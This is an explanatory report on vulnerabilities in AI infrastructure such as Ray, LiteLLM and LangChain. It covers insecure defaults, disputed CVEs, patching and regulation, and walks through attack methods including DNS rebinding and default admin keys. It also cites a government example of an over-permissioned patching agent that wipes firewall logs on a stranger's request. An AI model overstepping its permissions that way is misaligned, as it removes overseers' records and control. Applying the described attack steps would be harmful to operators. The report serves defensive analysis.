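It makes more sense to set patching deadlines by circumstances, as CISA's directive of June 2026 does for federal agencies, than to use one deadline for every flaw. A short deadline for all flaws would mostly waste effort, since attackers will never use the large majority, while a monthly one would have left Langflow servers open for weeks during active attacks. If strangers can reach a server and exploit a flaw in it without an account, and a working exploit is public, the operator should patch within a day or take the server offline until it is patched. The same flaw on a server that only a few colleagues can reach can usually wait for the next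 regular update, but it still needs a deadline because attackers return to old flaws.

Few owners are anywhere near that fast. Censys measured upgrades for some widely used business software outside AI. Each month, 5% to 9% of servers running Jenkins, which automates building software, moved to a newer version, and disclosures of new flaws made little difference. At 7% a month, about half would still be on the old version after nine months.

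Owners of Cleo's file-transfer software were even slower at first, upgrading a median of 1.9% of servers a month. Hinton reports that the rate rose to 38.4% after the disclosure of a critical flaw in October 2024. By January 2025, after a second fix and reports of attacks, 63% of the servers still online had been upgraded. Owners can evidently act quickly when they believe the danger is real, although more than a third of those servers had still not been upgraded.

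n8n is difficult to keep up to date. A median of 103 releases in about four months is close to one a day, and no team will test each one by hand. Operators could let minor updates install automatically, or follow only the security advisories and upgrade when one applies to them.

A deadline can't prevent attacks that begin before defenders know about the flaw. CISA added MONAI Label to its catalog on November 23, 76 days after the campaign began, and gave federal agencies until November 26 to comply. No patched release existed two days before the listing, so agencies may have been able to comply only by blocking outside access, turning on the login or switching the server off. Any of these steps would also have stopped the original attack, and all of them were possible before anyone knew about the flaw.

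## Who is responsible when the default setup is insecure?

The operators of MONAI Label servers could have turned on a login before the attackers' agents arrived, but people disagree about whether they should have had to. A secure default is a setting that is safe without any action by the person installing the software. Many AI products lack secure defaults, so someone who follows the shortest instructions may get a server that accepts commands from anyone who can reach it.

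Some makers hold the operator responsible for an insecure default setup. They wrote the software for trusted networks and trusted administrators, and they say so in the documentation. This argument has some force for AI tools, because many of them are designed to run code. A login is also a nuisance for someone trying out a program alone on a laptop, and a maker can't know which firewalls a company already has.

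Many security researchers argue that when large numbers of people make the same mistake, the design is at fault. CISA and agencies from several other countries took this view in joint guidance from 2023. They asked software makers to ship products that are safe out of the box and to stop using default passwords. They also suggested replacing hardening guides, which list what a customer must do to make a product safe, with "loosening guides", which explain the risk of switching a protection off.

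Both sides accept that operators make these mistakes. They disagree about whether a warning in the documentation is enough when the maker can predict that some operators won't follow it.

### Ray runs the jobs it receives

Ray is an open-source framework from Anyscale that runs Python jobs, such as training runs, across a cluster of machines. Its job interface didn't check who was submitting a job, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the cluster. Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* credits researchers at the security company Bishop Fox with finding the flaw in August 2023, and gives its severity as 9.8.

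Anyscale disputed that this was a vulnerability. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) labels it "Disputed" and records the company's position that the report is irrelevant, because the documentation says Ray is not for use outside a strictly controlled network. Anyscale had a point, since Ray exists to run submitted jobs and would be useless if a fix prevented that. But the researchers objected that Ray ran jobs for anyone, which a login would have prevented while still letting authorised users run whatever they liked.

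According to Wiz, attackers have exploited the flaw since September 2023, about two months before the CVE came out. PT Security's *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* describes campaigns, known as ShadowRay, in which attackers took over AI computing clusters and built a self-spreading botnet (a network of hijacked machines). It reports more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers, not all of them necessarily compromised.

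The dispute may also have made the flaw easier to miss, because a team that skips disputed entries would have skipped one that attackers were using. NVD lists the flaw under server-side request forgery, although the description fits missing authentication much better, so a search for missing-authentication flaws might not find it either.

Ray's developers added token authentication in version 2.52.0, which was available by late November 2025, more than two years after the discovery. It requires callers to supply a secret, but only if the operator turns it on. An optional login mostly helps operators who read security documentation, and they had probably already kept Ray off the internet.

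### How a web page reached a local server

The next Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, affected developers who had not exposed Ray to the network. They ran it on their own machines, where it accepted connections only from local programs. But a web browser is a local program, so code from a website the developer visited could connect to Ray.

Browsers normally stop a page from reading what another site or service sends back. They tell sites apart by name, and an attack called DNS rebinding takes advantage of this:

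1. A developer who is running Ray opens a hostile page, or an ordinary page with a hostile advertisement.
2. The attacker changes the address behind the hostile site's name, so that the name now leads to the developer's own machine.
3. The page sends another request to the same name. The browser allows it, because the name hasn't changed, and the request arrives at Ray.
4. Ray accepts the request as a job and runs the attacker's code.

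Ray's developers had tried to prevent attacks through browsers by rejecting requests whose identifying text named a browser. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) explains that this defence failed because a script on a web page can change that text. The advisory attributes the flaw to the "longstanding decision" to leave critical endpoints without authentication. Requiring a token would probably have stopped the attack, since the hostile page could not supply it. A local service can also reject requests addressed to a name other than its own. This works against DNS rebinding because the request still carries the name of the attacker's site.

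This time the developers treated the problem as a vulnerability. They fixed it in version 2.52.0 and strengthened the fix in 2.52.1, according to the security company Resecurity.

Estimates of the danger varied. GitLab scores the flaw 9.6, while Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates it "Important" rather than critical because the victim has to visit a page. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) includes an assessment dated November 28, 2025, when CISA had seen only a demonstration of the attack and judged that attackers couldn't automate it.

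Attackers were exploiting the Ray vulnerability by August 2026, and CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix it, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026). The November update already protected anyone who had installed it, so the short deadline was for those who had put it off for almost nine months.

The security company Corgea points out that Ray's guidance already included a warning to use the job service only with access controls. The warning was sound, but a developer could reasonably have thought that accepting only local connections was such a control. The case weakens the argument for relying on trusted networks, because even when the network is a single laptop, its browser runs code written by strangers.

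### LiteLLM's example key

In February 2026, the security company Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 294 (9.6%) accepted the example administrator key printed in LiteLLM's setup guide (Shriki, *Off Guard*, 2026). Of those 294, 191 had no key set and would have accepted any key, while the other 103 still used the one from the guide (The Hacker News, *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin*, 2026).

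LiteLLM calls this credential the master key. It is the administrator's password, and setting it also turns on authentication. Before version 1.82.0-stable, released at the end of February, a gateway started without a master key treated every caller as an administrator. The last column of the table shows why upgrading solved only part of the problem.

| Gateways in the scan | Number | Share | Effect of upgrading to 1.82.0-stable |
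| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected the example key | 2,780 | 90.4% | None needed for this problem |
| Had no key | 191 | 6.2% | Callers no longer become administrators automatically |
| Still had the example key | 103 | 3.4% | Anyone who knows the example key can still log in |

Operators in the last group have to change the key themselves, which they can do without upgrading.

The 9.6% rate may be too high if some of the 3,074 gateways were decoys, because people who run decoys have a good reason to let them accept easy keys. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 gateways, but Wiz thinks most of them were decoys or test systems, so there is no comparable newer figure.

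Attackers look for weak keys. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports that the lab's decoys received 569 requests, each with a guessed master key, between April 15 and May 24, 2026.

An attacker with administrator rights can read the provider keys stored on the gateway and create a route that forwards requests to any address, including the internal one that supplies cloud credentials. Wiz obtained such credentials in its tests. The extra token that some clouds require didn't prevent this, because LiteLLM can forward headers the caller chooses.

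No source reports an attack of this kind on a real company. LiteLLM's developers haven't restricted the routes, and Shriki says the feature isn't considered a vulnerability. The reasoning is that administrators are trusted, which holds only if strangers can't become administrators.

### A policy that excludes setup mistakes

LiteLLM's developers take a similar position on open gateways. LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* says that attacks that depend on a setup mistake are "explicitly not in scope", and gives a missing master key as its example. The policy offers $500 to $1,500 for reports of ways a stranger could reach protected data, such as provider keys. A stranger could steal the same keys from a gateway with no master key, but the policy excludes that case because it depends on the operator's mistake.

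This rule makes sense for paying rewards, since the project would otherwise owe money for every badly configured server somebody found, but it is a poor way to decide what to fix. The developers don't seem to have used it for that, because they ended automatic administrator access in 1.82.0-stable even though the policy didn't cover a missing key. They didn't give that change its own CVE, so an operator who reads only CVE titles could have missed it.

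The setup guide took longer to change and still used the example key on September 9, 2026, the day Wiz published its report. An earlier LiteLLM start-up file also contained the example key, with a comment at the top saying that the file's credentials were placeholders for local testing and that operators should generate random ones before relying on the gateway. LiteLLM's *Quickstart* now includes a command that generates a random key, and the gateway will not start without one.

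With the new instructions, a beginner runs one extra command. They don't replace the keys on servers already running, and an operator could presumably still paste in the old example. DeltaLLM, another gateway, is stricter, because it won't start with a placeholder value and requires a master key of at least 32 characters.

### One flaw scored 2.1, 4.7 and 7.2

The disagreement about trusted administrators also affects severity scores. A guardrail is a check that a gateway applies to prompts or replies, for instance to block personal data. LiteLLM lets administrators write their own guardrails in Python. The function for testing a new guardrail restricted the code it ran, but the functions for creating or changing a real one did not, a flaw tracked as CVE-2026-59821.

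Wiz describes the flaw as root-level code execution, and its test code did run as root inside the gateway's container. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026) reproduces the project's advisory, which rates the flaw's severity as low, though others scored it higher.

| Who scored it | Score | CVSS version | Privileges the attacker needs | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiteLLM's developers | 2.1 | 4.0 | High | Low |
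| GitLab | 4.7 | 3.1 | High | Low |
| Red Hat and NVD | 7.2 | 3.1 | High | High |

All of them assume that the attacker is already an administrator. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) gives the same damage rating as the developers, so its higher score comes mainly from the older formula. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* rates the damage as high because the attacker's code can read every secret available to the gateway and change or stop anything it does. That seems right, since the project's own advisory mentions arbitrary code execution and exposed secrets, which are hard to reconcile with a low damage rating.

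The best defence of the low score is that administrators can already run code on a LiteLLM gateway by registering local tool servers, which the gateway starts as programs. The Hacker News (2026) calls this a design trade-off rather than a bug. On this view, the guardrail flaw gives an administrator hardly any new power.

But according to the advisory, LiteLLM could also treat callers as administrators if no master key was set, in which case an attacker would need no privileges. Changing only the privileges entry in Red Hat's calculation from "high" to "none" raises the score from 7.2 to 9.8. LiteLLM's *v1.82.0* release notes list a fix for "unauthenticated RCE" in custom code guardrails. This is probably the same flaw, although the notes don't give a CVE number.

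The flaw was therefore minor for a gateway with a strong key and a few trusted administrators, but an emergency for any of the 191 gateways without a key that had the guardrail feature. A single published score can't reflect both cases, so an operator has to check the setup before deciding how urgent the patch is.

LiteLLM also had a flaw that falls outside this dispute because it was a programming error that no instruction in the setup guide would have prevented. In CVE-2026-59822, the code that checked logins for MCP connections accepted tokens it couldn't verify, treating them as if they belonged to an outside service.

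Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that the developers fixed this flaw in version 1.84.0 in April, and that Wiz's decoys recorded an attack on July 7, a day before the CVE came out. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on September 2. It gave strangers access to connected tools but not administrator rights, so an attacker couldn't use it to reach the guardrail flaw. The operator's choices still affected the damage, because strangers could use only the tool servers the operator had opened to every user.

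### What the Cyber Resilience Act asks of makers

The EU's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act makes secure defaults a legal requirement. It covers hardware and software that companies supply on the EU market, wherever the maker is based.

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| December 10, 2024 | The act enters into force |
| September 11, 2026 | Makers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
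| December 11, 2027 | The main duties apply, including secure defaults |

From December 2027, the act requires makers to supply products with a secure default configuration and to protect them against unauthorised access, for example through authentication. A maker and a business customer may agree on a different configuration for a tailor-made product. The act also forbids supplying a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Products on the market before that date are exempt from these duties unless the maker substantially changes them.

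The reporting duty also covers older products. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. CISA's warning about Ray and its listing of the LiteLLM flaw came shortly before this duty began.

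The act also indirectly addresses the trusted-network argument. Makers must assess a product's risks based on both its intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable use, which may differ from what the instructions describe. Ray's documentation can limit the intended purpose to controlled networks. But after years of attacks on exposed clusters, a regulator could well decide that running Ray on the open internet is reasonably foreseeable, and the maker would then have to take that use into account in the design.

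Open-source projects get different treatment depending on whether there is a business behind them:

- **Non-commercial projects.** The act doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Volunteers who contribute code to somebody else's project have no duties under it.
- **Stewards.** A foundation or similar body that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use has lighter duties. It needs a security policy, must cooperate with the authorities and has to report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development. The authorities can't fine it.
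- **Companies.** A business that supplies open-source software commercially has the full duties of a manufacturer. So does one that builds open-source parts into its own product, and it must check those parts with due care.

Publishing the source code therefore doesn't exempt a company from the act. LiteLLM's developers also offer a hosted version, LiteLLM Cloud, so a regulator would be more likely to treat the project as commercial. The decision could depend on how the free software and the paid services are connected. A hobbyist whose project had the same unsafe default would have no duty to change it, but a company that built a product on that project would.

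### Which argument do the cases support?

The cases support the argument for secure defaults more than the makers' argument that users are responsible. Attackers found enough open Ray clusters to build a botnet, despite Ray's clear warning. LiteLLM's guide included an instruction to replace the example key, but 103 gateways still had it. Both products could have required a login without interfering with their intended use. The makers later added or strengthened authentication, although they may have been responding to publicity rather than changing their minds about who was at fault.

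LiteLLM's developers could correct the guide for everybody with one change, whereas thousands of operators would each have had to notice the same comment. The makers of a tool also learn about attacks on its users sooner than most users do. Because they are usually in a better position to prevent a predictable mistake, there is good reason to hold them responsible for what happens when someone installs the product and changes nothing. The same reasoning applies to people who write standards, such as the first MCP specification, which left login rules to each developer.

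The makers have a stronger argument when they say that some users must be able to run code. Ray would be useless if it refused to run jobs from authorised users, and software can't protect a company from an administrator who gives the password away. Operators are also responsible for protections they remove. Ollama accepts only local connections by default, but thousands of operators have opened it to the internet. Operators are responsible for patching too, once a fix exists and the maker has announced it properly.

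The LiteLLM figures partly support the makers' view, because about nine in ten gateways rejected the example key, so most operators had evidently set their own. It is unclear how much the new defaults have helped, since LiteLLM's guide changed only after September 9 and the August scan contained too many decoys to compare with February's. A new scan that removed decoys and separated old installations from new ones would give a better answer.

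## Which security practices are skipped in fast AI deployments, and why?

Safer defaults protect people who install a program without changing its settings. Operators still have to patch the program, limit what it can access and detect break-ins. Two government documents describe this work in enough detail to serve as a standard for judging which practices organisations skip.

In July 2024, NIST published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), which adds advice on AI to NIST's general framework for writing secure software and ranks each task as high, medium or low priority. It covers building a model and putting it into other software but excludes deploying and running the result, so it leaves out much of what goes wrong on Langflow and Ollama servers, such as open network ports and late patches.

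The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) fills part of this gap. Six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote it, and CISA (2026) announced it on May 1. It covers LLM agents from design to daily operation, and advises organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems in general, according to New Business.

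| Practice | NIST, 2024 | Six agencies, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping an inventory | Models may need to go on the organisation's list of assets | A registry of agents and outside components, compared regularly with the agents actually running |
| Security review before launch | Threat modelling, a high priority | Threat modelling, simulated attacks and a gradual launch |
| Logins and secrets | A constant search for secrets stored as plain text | Separate keys or certificates for each agent |
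| Patching | Running systems are out of scope | Components that are up to date before use |
| Pinning and checking dependencies | Digital signatures, and records of where each component came from | A list of approved tools and versions, with regular checks |
| Least privilege and isolation | Minimum access to models and training systems | Minimum permissions, with high-risk agents kept apart |
| Treating model output as untrusted | Malicious code in outputs is among the threats to plan for | Controls wherever information enters or leaves, including tool calls |
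| Logging | Constant monitoring of development systems, a high priority | Readable records of tool use, which agents can't alter |

Private companies don't have to follow either document, and Booth and colleagues call theirs a starting point rather than a checklist. Skipping a practice may be reasonable for a particular system, and most of the evidence doesn't show whether a practice was skipped for a good reason or through neglect.

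The evidence comes from internet scans, surveys and studies of source code. A scan can show that a server accepts requests from strangers, but not how that happened. A survey shows what people say about their own company. A code study shows what developers wrote, but not how operators configured the software.

### What breached companies told IBM

The most widely quoted survey figures come from IBM's annual reports on data breaches. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, does the interviews, and IBM pays for the work and analyses the results. For the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), the institute interviewed security staff, IT staff and senior managers who knew first-hand about a breach at their organisation. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) announced the next edition, and ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* describes that edition's findings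 and methods in more detail.

| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisations, all with a recent breach | 600 | 602 |
| Interviews | 3,470 | 3,558 |
| Period of the breaches | March 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to February 2026 |
| Had a security incident involving an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Of these, lacked proper access controls for AI | 97% | 92% |
| Had a finished AI governance policy | 37% | 32% |
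| Had an incident involving AI that staff used without approval | 20% | 43% |

The 97% is a share of only the organisations that had an AI incident, about 78 of the 600, so it describes roughly 76 organisations. The 92% describes about 116 of the 602. Joos (2026) words this correctly in *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, but a hurried reader could take the number as applying to companies in general.

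Neither percentage shows that missing controls led to the incidents, because companies without an incident may lack the same controls. The 2026 report allows a rough comparison. ComplexDiscovery reports that 40% of the whole sample applied access controls to AI models and data. If only 8% of the organisations with an AI incident had such controls, the share among the others can be calculated:

- 21% × 8% ≈ 1.7% of the sample had an AI incident despite proper controls
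- (40% − 1.7%) ÷ 79% ≈ 48% of the organisations without an AI incident had controls

The gap between 8% and 48% is at best weak evidence that the controls help. The two questions were different, since one was about "proper" controls and the other about any controls at all. People who have just investigated a breach also have good reason to call their old controls inadequate.

The fall from 97% to 92% isn't evidence of improvement either, because Ponemon recruits a new, non-random sample each year. Its researchers think the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes. IBM's findings also favour the access-management products it sells.

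### Inventory and review before launch

Operators can't patch or switch off a server they don't know about. In the 2025 survey, only 37% of organisations had an AI policy, and 34% of those regularly checked for AI that staff were using without approval, or about 13% of the full sample. In the 2026 report, the figure for these checks was 29%.

Incidents involving unapproved AI more than doubled between the two reports, but they include cases such as an employee pasting customer records into a public chatbot, which exposes data but doesn't let anyone run code on a company server. Scans are better evidence of forgotten servers, such as the Ollama servers where strangers' entries had stayed in the model list for months.

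ComplexDiscovery recommends starting with a search for unreported AI systems rather than a written policy. Network traffic, login records and expense claims for AI subscriptions can reveal these systems.

A security review before launch should include threat modelling, or working out what an attacker might want from a system and how they could get it. The surveys measure this only indirectly. Among organisations with an AI policy in 2025, 45% had a strict approval process for new AI systems and 22% tested them with simulated attacks, or about 17% and 8% of all 600 organisations. An approval process can be a formality in which a manager signs off on an untested system.

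These figures need some caution because the 2025 report is inconsistent about policies. It says in one place that 63% of organisations had no AI governance policy or hadn't finished one, and in another that 87% had no policy or process to reduce AI risk. The second question may have been narrower, but the report doesn't explain the difference.

### Missing logins have the best evidence

Scans, surveys and code studies all indicate that authentication is often missing or broken. Zhou and colleagues found that about 40% of the MCP servers they reached let anyone use their tools, and nearly one in ten LiteLLM gateways accepted the example key from the setup guide. The IBM surveys are consistent with this, but their evidence is limited.

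In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (2025), Shen, Dai and colleagues collected 221 flaws from the 50 agent applications with the most stars on GitHub. They searched the CVE database, the projects' own security notices and ordinary bug reports, so the 221 include flaws that never received a CVE. Thirty-five concerned authentication or authorisation, the check on what a logged-in user may do. The researchers observed that many developers put the main functions first and neglected permissions.

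These results cover more than one kind of mistake, though the effect is similar for an attacker. A missing login found by a scan may be the operator's choice, while a broken permission check is the software maker's error.

Only 46% of organisations in the 2026 report secured the credentials that machines and agents use in their AI work. The six agencies warn against giving several agents the same permanent key. Anyone who steals the key can act as any of those agents, and in the records, this will look like normal activity by a trusted agent.

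In the 2026 survey, the most common causes of AI incidents were compromised applications, plug-ins or programming interfaces (27%) and mistakes in cloud settings (27%). Joos gives "about one in five" for such entry points, but IBM's announcement is the better source.

### Patching doesn't help if the fix doesn't work

Organisations patch slowly in general. *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models have changed vulnerability research, cites a Verizon finding that, across all kinds of software, organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. For AI products, the clearest sign of slow patching is the many outdated n8n servers.

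Shen and colleagues studied an earlier delay, between the report of a flaw and the maker's fix. Developers who acted took a median of 11 days, but that figure leaves out 62 flaws for which they had done nothing. If those are counted as still waiting, the median for all 221 flaws is between 11 and 50 days.

The researchers also checked whether each fix worked.

| Result | Flaws | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
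| The attack no longer works | 104 | 47.1% |
| The attack works only if the user chooses unsafe settings | 12 | 5.4% |
| The developers tried to fix the flaw, but the attack still works | 43 | 19.5% |
| The developers have done nothing | 62 | 28.1% |

The last two rows add up to 105 flaws, or 47.5%. An operator who installed every update on the day it came out would still have been vulnerable to these flaws.

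Incomplete filters account for 24 of the 43 failed fixes. LangChain's PALChain, which answered maths and logic questions by running code from a model, had several of these failures in a row. The developers blocked certain code, researchers found a way around the block, and the developers extended the block. Eventually one of the developers wrote that this type of filter could never guarantee safety.

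In another 17 cases, the developers only warned users or moved the dangerous code to a package labelled experimental. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* shows that users can easily mistake such a move for a fix.

### How Consumer Reports checked a fix

Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products, was building a prototype that would answer questions such as which lightweight snowblower had the highest rating. The prototype used a LangChain component in which a model writes Python code to search a table and LangChain runs it. Before going further, Consumer Reports asked the security company Include Security to review the design.

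Include Security's reviewers first searched vulnerability databases and found nothing on the first page of results. Later, with access to the source code, they found that the component had a known flaw, CVE-2023-39659. The recommended fix was to upgrade to LangChain 0.0.325 or later.

The reviewers couldn't see how anyone could have fixed a component whose purpose was to run generated code, so they read the newer version and found that it still ran the model's code. A function with "sanitize" in its name removed only spaces, backticks and the word "python" from around the code, which didn't make it any safer.

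LangChain's developers said they were retiring the component, but they had moved it to an experimental package, where it worked as before. Two vulnerability databases listed the flaw as fixed. This was arguably true of the main package, but anyone who used the component from the experimental package still had the flaw. The developers had discussed real solutions, including running the code in a restricted environment, but an automated assistant closed three of those discussions after they became inactive.

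Consumer Reports then questioned whether it needed to run Python at all and began trying other designs. Its engineers learned to involve security experts early and to check that a published fix deals with the underlying problem.

This was one component at one organisation, but Shen and colleagues found 12 flaws that developers had handled by moving code to an experimental package. A team can check a fix by reading the code change to see whether untrusted text still reaches the dangerous call. It should also confirm that the release it plans to install includes the change, since Langflow 1.8.2 was released without a fix listed in its release notes.

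Few small teams can do this for every update. It makes most sense for components that run code by design, where a complete fix is hardest.

### Pinned versions and poisoned updates

Most AI applications depend on dozens of outside packages. If a project names a package without a version, the installer normally fetches the newest one, whoever published it. Pinning means naming one exact version, preferably with a hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents:

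```text
# Fetches whatever is newest today
example-tool

# Fetches version 2.4.1, and only if the file matches
example-tool==2.4.1 --hash=sha256:<fingerprint of the reviewed file>
```

With the second form, the installer rejects a changed file even if an attacker has replaced it under the same version number.

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how an agent's tool can become malicious after it has been approved. A team may review the tool carefully, but the agent framework then accepts later updates to the tool's code. A malicious update can act during normal use and still return the expected result. Prompt filters don't help because the attack is in the tool's code, and nothing suspicious reaches the model.

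Attackers publish malicious AI packages, such as the n8n add-ons of January 2026. Those add-ons contained harmful code from the start, so pinning a version would have installed the same code every time. Only a check before the first installation could have protected their users.

It is hard to say how many teams skip these steps. In the 2025 IBM survey, 30% of organisations with an AI incident blamed the supply chain, but that category combines compromised applications, plug-ins and APIs, so the figure doesn't show whether pinning would have prevented any of the incidents.

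Some teams may also have a sensible reason not to pin versions, because a pinned package doesn't receive security fixes either. Teams that pin therefore need to review and install updates on a regular schedule, and install urgent ones sooner.

### Excessive permissions and unchecked output

Least privilege means giving each program only the access its task requires. The six agencies illustrate the risk of granting more with an agent that installs security patches and can write to the whole file system. Someone outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. An agent that could write only to the folders it updates could not have changed the logs.

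Isolation limits the damage in a similar way, but Shen and colleagues found that developers used it against only two flaws, while they tried to filter out dangerous input for 93. A filter usually takes only a few extra lines of code.

The comparison makes isolation look rarer than it is. Many projects offer a version that runs in a container, but the count includes it only if the developers added it in response to a particular flaw. Isolating the server also wouldn't help with some flaws, such as a script that runs in a visitor's browser.

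Isolation matters more when an application trusts a model's output, as many do. Of the 68 flaws in agents' tools, 52 came from passing a model's output to a tool without adequate checks. This was the most common of the 16 root causes in the study, accounting for 23.5% of all 221 flaws. Code injection, which often results from this cause, had the highest average severity of any flaw type, at 9.24.

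Wang and colleagues found that a much lower share of flaws, 4.5%, involved a model's output. The samples probably explain most of the difference. Wang and colleagues included dashboards and training tools, which may never act on a model's answer, while Shen and colleagues looked only at agents, which do so constantly. The higher figure is more relevant to a team building an agent.

### Logs

Without good records, a company that discovers an intruder may not be able to tell which keys the intruder read, and has to replace all of them. In the 2025 survey, 8% of organisations didn't know whether their breach had involved an AI system, and 11% didn't know whether they'd had an incident with unapproved AI. Possible reasons are that logs were missing or that the person Ponemon interviewed hadn't seen them.

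Agents are harder to log than most software. According to the six agencies, agents produce long, repetitive records in which useful signals are hard to find, and their tools may run outside the part of the system that the company monitors. The agencies recommend recording tool use in a form people can read and preventing agents from writing to the logs. An intruder on one of VulnCheck's Langflow decoys switched off the audit log, which is easier when the log is on the compromised machine.

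### Why do teams skip these steps?

Surveys usually record which security practices a company lacks, but not why, so most explanations are plausible guesses. Some of the best direct evidence comes from developers' replies to vulnerability reports. Shen and colleagues found ten flaws for which developers had replied to the report but taken no action. In most of them, a tool acted on a model's output.

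Security restrictions can make software less useful. A developer of MetaGPT, an agent that writes and tests software, replied that "there is always a tradeoff between security and functionality". MetaGPT has to run the programs it writes, and some legitimate programs delete files, so a rule against deleting files would break it. A Langflow developer doubted that even a sandbox would keep attackers out, and thought no security change to the component was worth making.

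**Unclear ownership.** The same Langflow developer expected administrators to prevent customers from running code. A LlamaIndex developer likewise said that people who build on its database feature are responsible for using it safely. Those people may assume that a popular framework is already protected against the danger. Responsibility can also be unclear within a company. Only 19% of organisations in the 2026 report said that their AI governance and security teams worked together. ComplexDiscovery cautions that respondents could choose several answers from a list, so some of the other 81% may also have teams that work together. The survey also doesn't show that a lack of cooperation led to breaches.

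**Prototypes and research code.** LangChain's developers created the experimental package so that people could contribute new ideas without anyone mistaking them for finished software. The Consumer Reports case suggests that the "experimental" label is easy to miss. Most of the open MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, so people do put prototypes on the internet, but we don't know how many prototypes go on to handle real customers' data without a review. MONAI Label and Sarathi-Serve, both research tools, had serious flaws that their developers were slow to fix or hadn't fixed, but two examples can't establish that research code is worse than other code.

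**Frequent and breaking releases.** n8n has released a new version almost every day, which may be part of why operators fall behind. It can't be the whole explanation, because owners of Jenkins, a much older product, also upgrade slowly. The evidence is clearer that breaking changes can undo a protection. When PyTorch's restricted loading rejected models made with flair, flair's developers turned the restriction off for all their users.

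**Code written by AI** is the best-measured of the suggested causes, though the measurements don't cover real attacks. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared older and newer language models and found that no model family had closed the gap between code that works and code that is secure. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 1.5 Pro in both function and security, so the gap was almost unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro did better on path traversal than the other recent models, and several families got worse at avoiding unsafe deserialisation.

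Reviewers could catch these errors, but they may not have time. Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify?* that coding agents now write code faster than people can review it. They used a language model to look for patterns that suggest a security risk in 16,112 file changes, drawn from 4,022 contributions by agents such as Copilot and Devin, and checked some of the results by hand. A risky pattern isn't necessarily a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and without a comparable sample of human work, the results can't show that people would have done better. AI-written code is also unlikely to explain the LangChain flaws of early 2023, which appeared before coding agents were in wide use.

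IBM attributes the missing controls to haste. Its *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) says that organisations are bypassing security "in favor of do-it-now AI adoption", and its *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* connects the risk to companies that want to keep a competitive edge. The published results measure the missing controls but not the reasons for skipping them. Shen and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that developers avoid strict lists of permitted operations because a more limited agent would be harder to sell. That is plausible, but they infer it from how agents are designed.

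Competition probably leads some companies to launch before they are ready. But research tools under little commercial pressure had the same errors, so these errors can occur without it. The evidence for unclear ownership as a cause seems stronger, because developers have said publicly that they expect someone else to handle the risk.

### Did earlier technologies go through the same phase?

Some of this neglect may be normal for a young technology. Many owners once left databases open to the internet without a password, and habits and default settings later improved. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* compares unapproved AI tools with the cloud services that employees adopted on their own a decade ago, which most organisations eventually brought under control. Kiteworks, which sells data-protection software, adds that the comparison has limits because an AI tool can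 process and reuse the data it receives, while a file-sharing account mostly stores it.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) similarly predicts that agent security will develop as supply-chain security did between 2010 and 2020, when serious incidents prompted many of the defences.

Most of the types of flaw are familiar coding errors with familiar remedies, which supports this view. The six agencies also advise organisations to manage AI within their existing security programmes rather than as a separate field. PyTorch and LiteLLM have made their defaults safer, a few years after they became popular.

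However, according to the same survey of agent security, defences against slower, longer-running attacks will emerge only if researchers build suitable tests and standards bodies take up the work. Operators may also have less time to learn than database owners did. *SoK* describes demonstrations in which people built working exploits from public fixes within hours, and attackers' AI agents found the MONAI Label flaw within minutes.

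The earlier phases haven't fully ended. IBM didn't track mistakes in cloud settings as a cause of breaches in 2015, but in its 2026 report they were tied for the most common cause of AI incidents.

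## Which measures prevent or contain code execution?

Some measures remove a flaw, so that untrusted text no longer reaches a sink. Others contain the damage by limiting what an attacker's code can read, change or contact once it is running. For example, if a calculator tool runs Python, developers can remove the flaw by restricting the tool to arithmetic, or contain the damage by running the Python in a locked-down container. Removal is better where possible, because the feature stays safe even if someone later misconfigures the container. But developers can only remove flaws they know about, and a product that runs code by design can't remove the sink.

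### Matching the flaw to the fix

| Flaw | Fix that removes it | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text evaluated as code | A parser that accepts only the operations the feature needs | Someone later adds an operation that can call other code |
| Unsafe deserialisation | A data-only format, such as safetensors for weights or JSON for messages | Memory errors in the program that reads the data |
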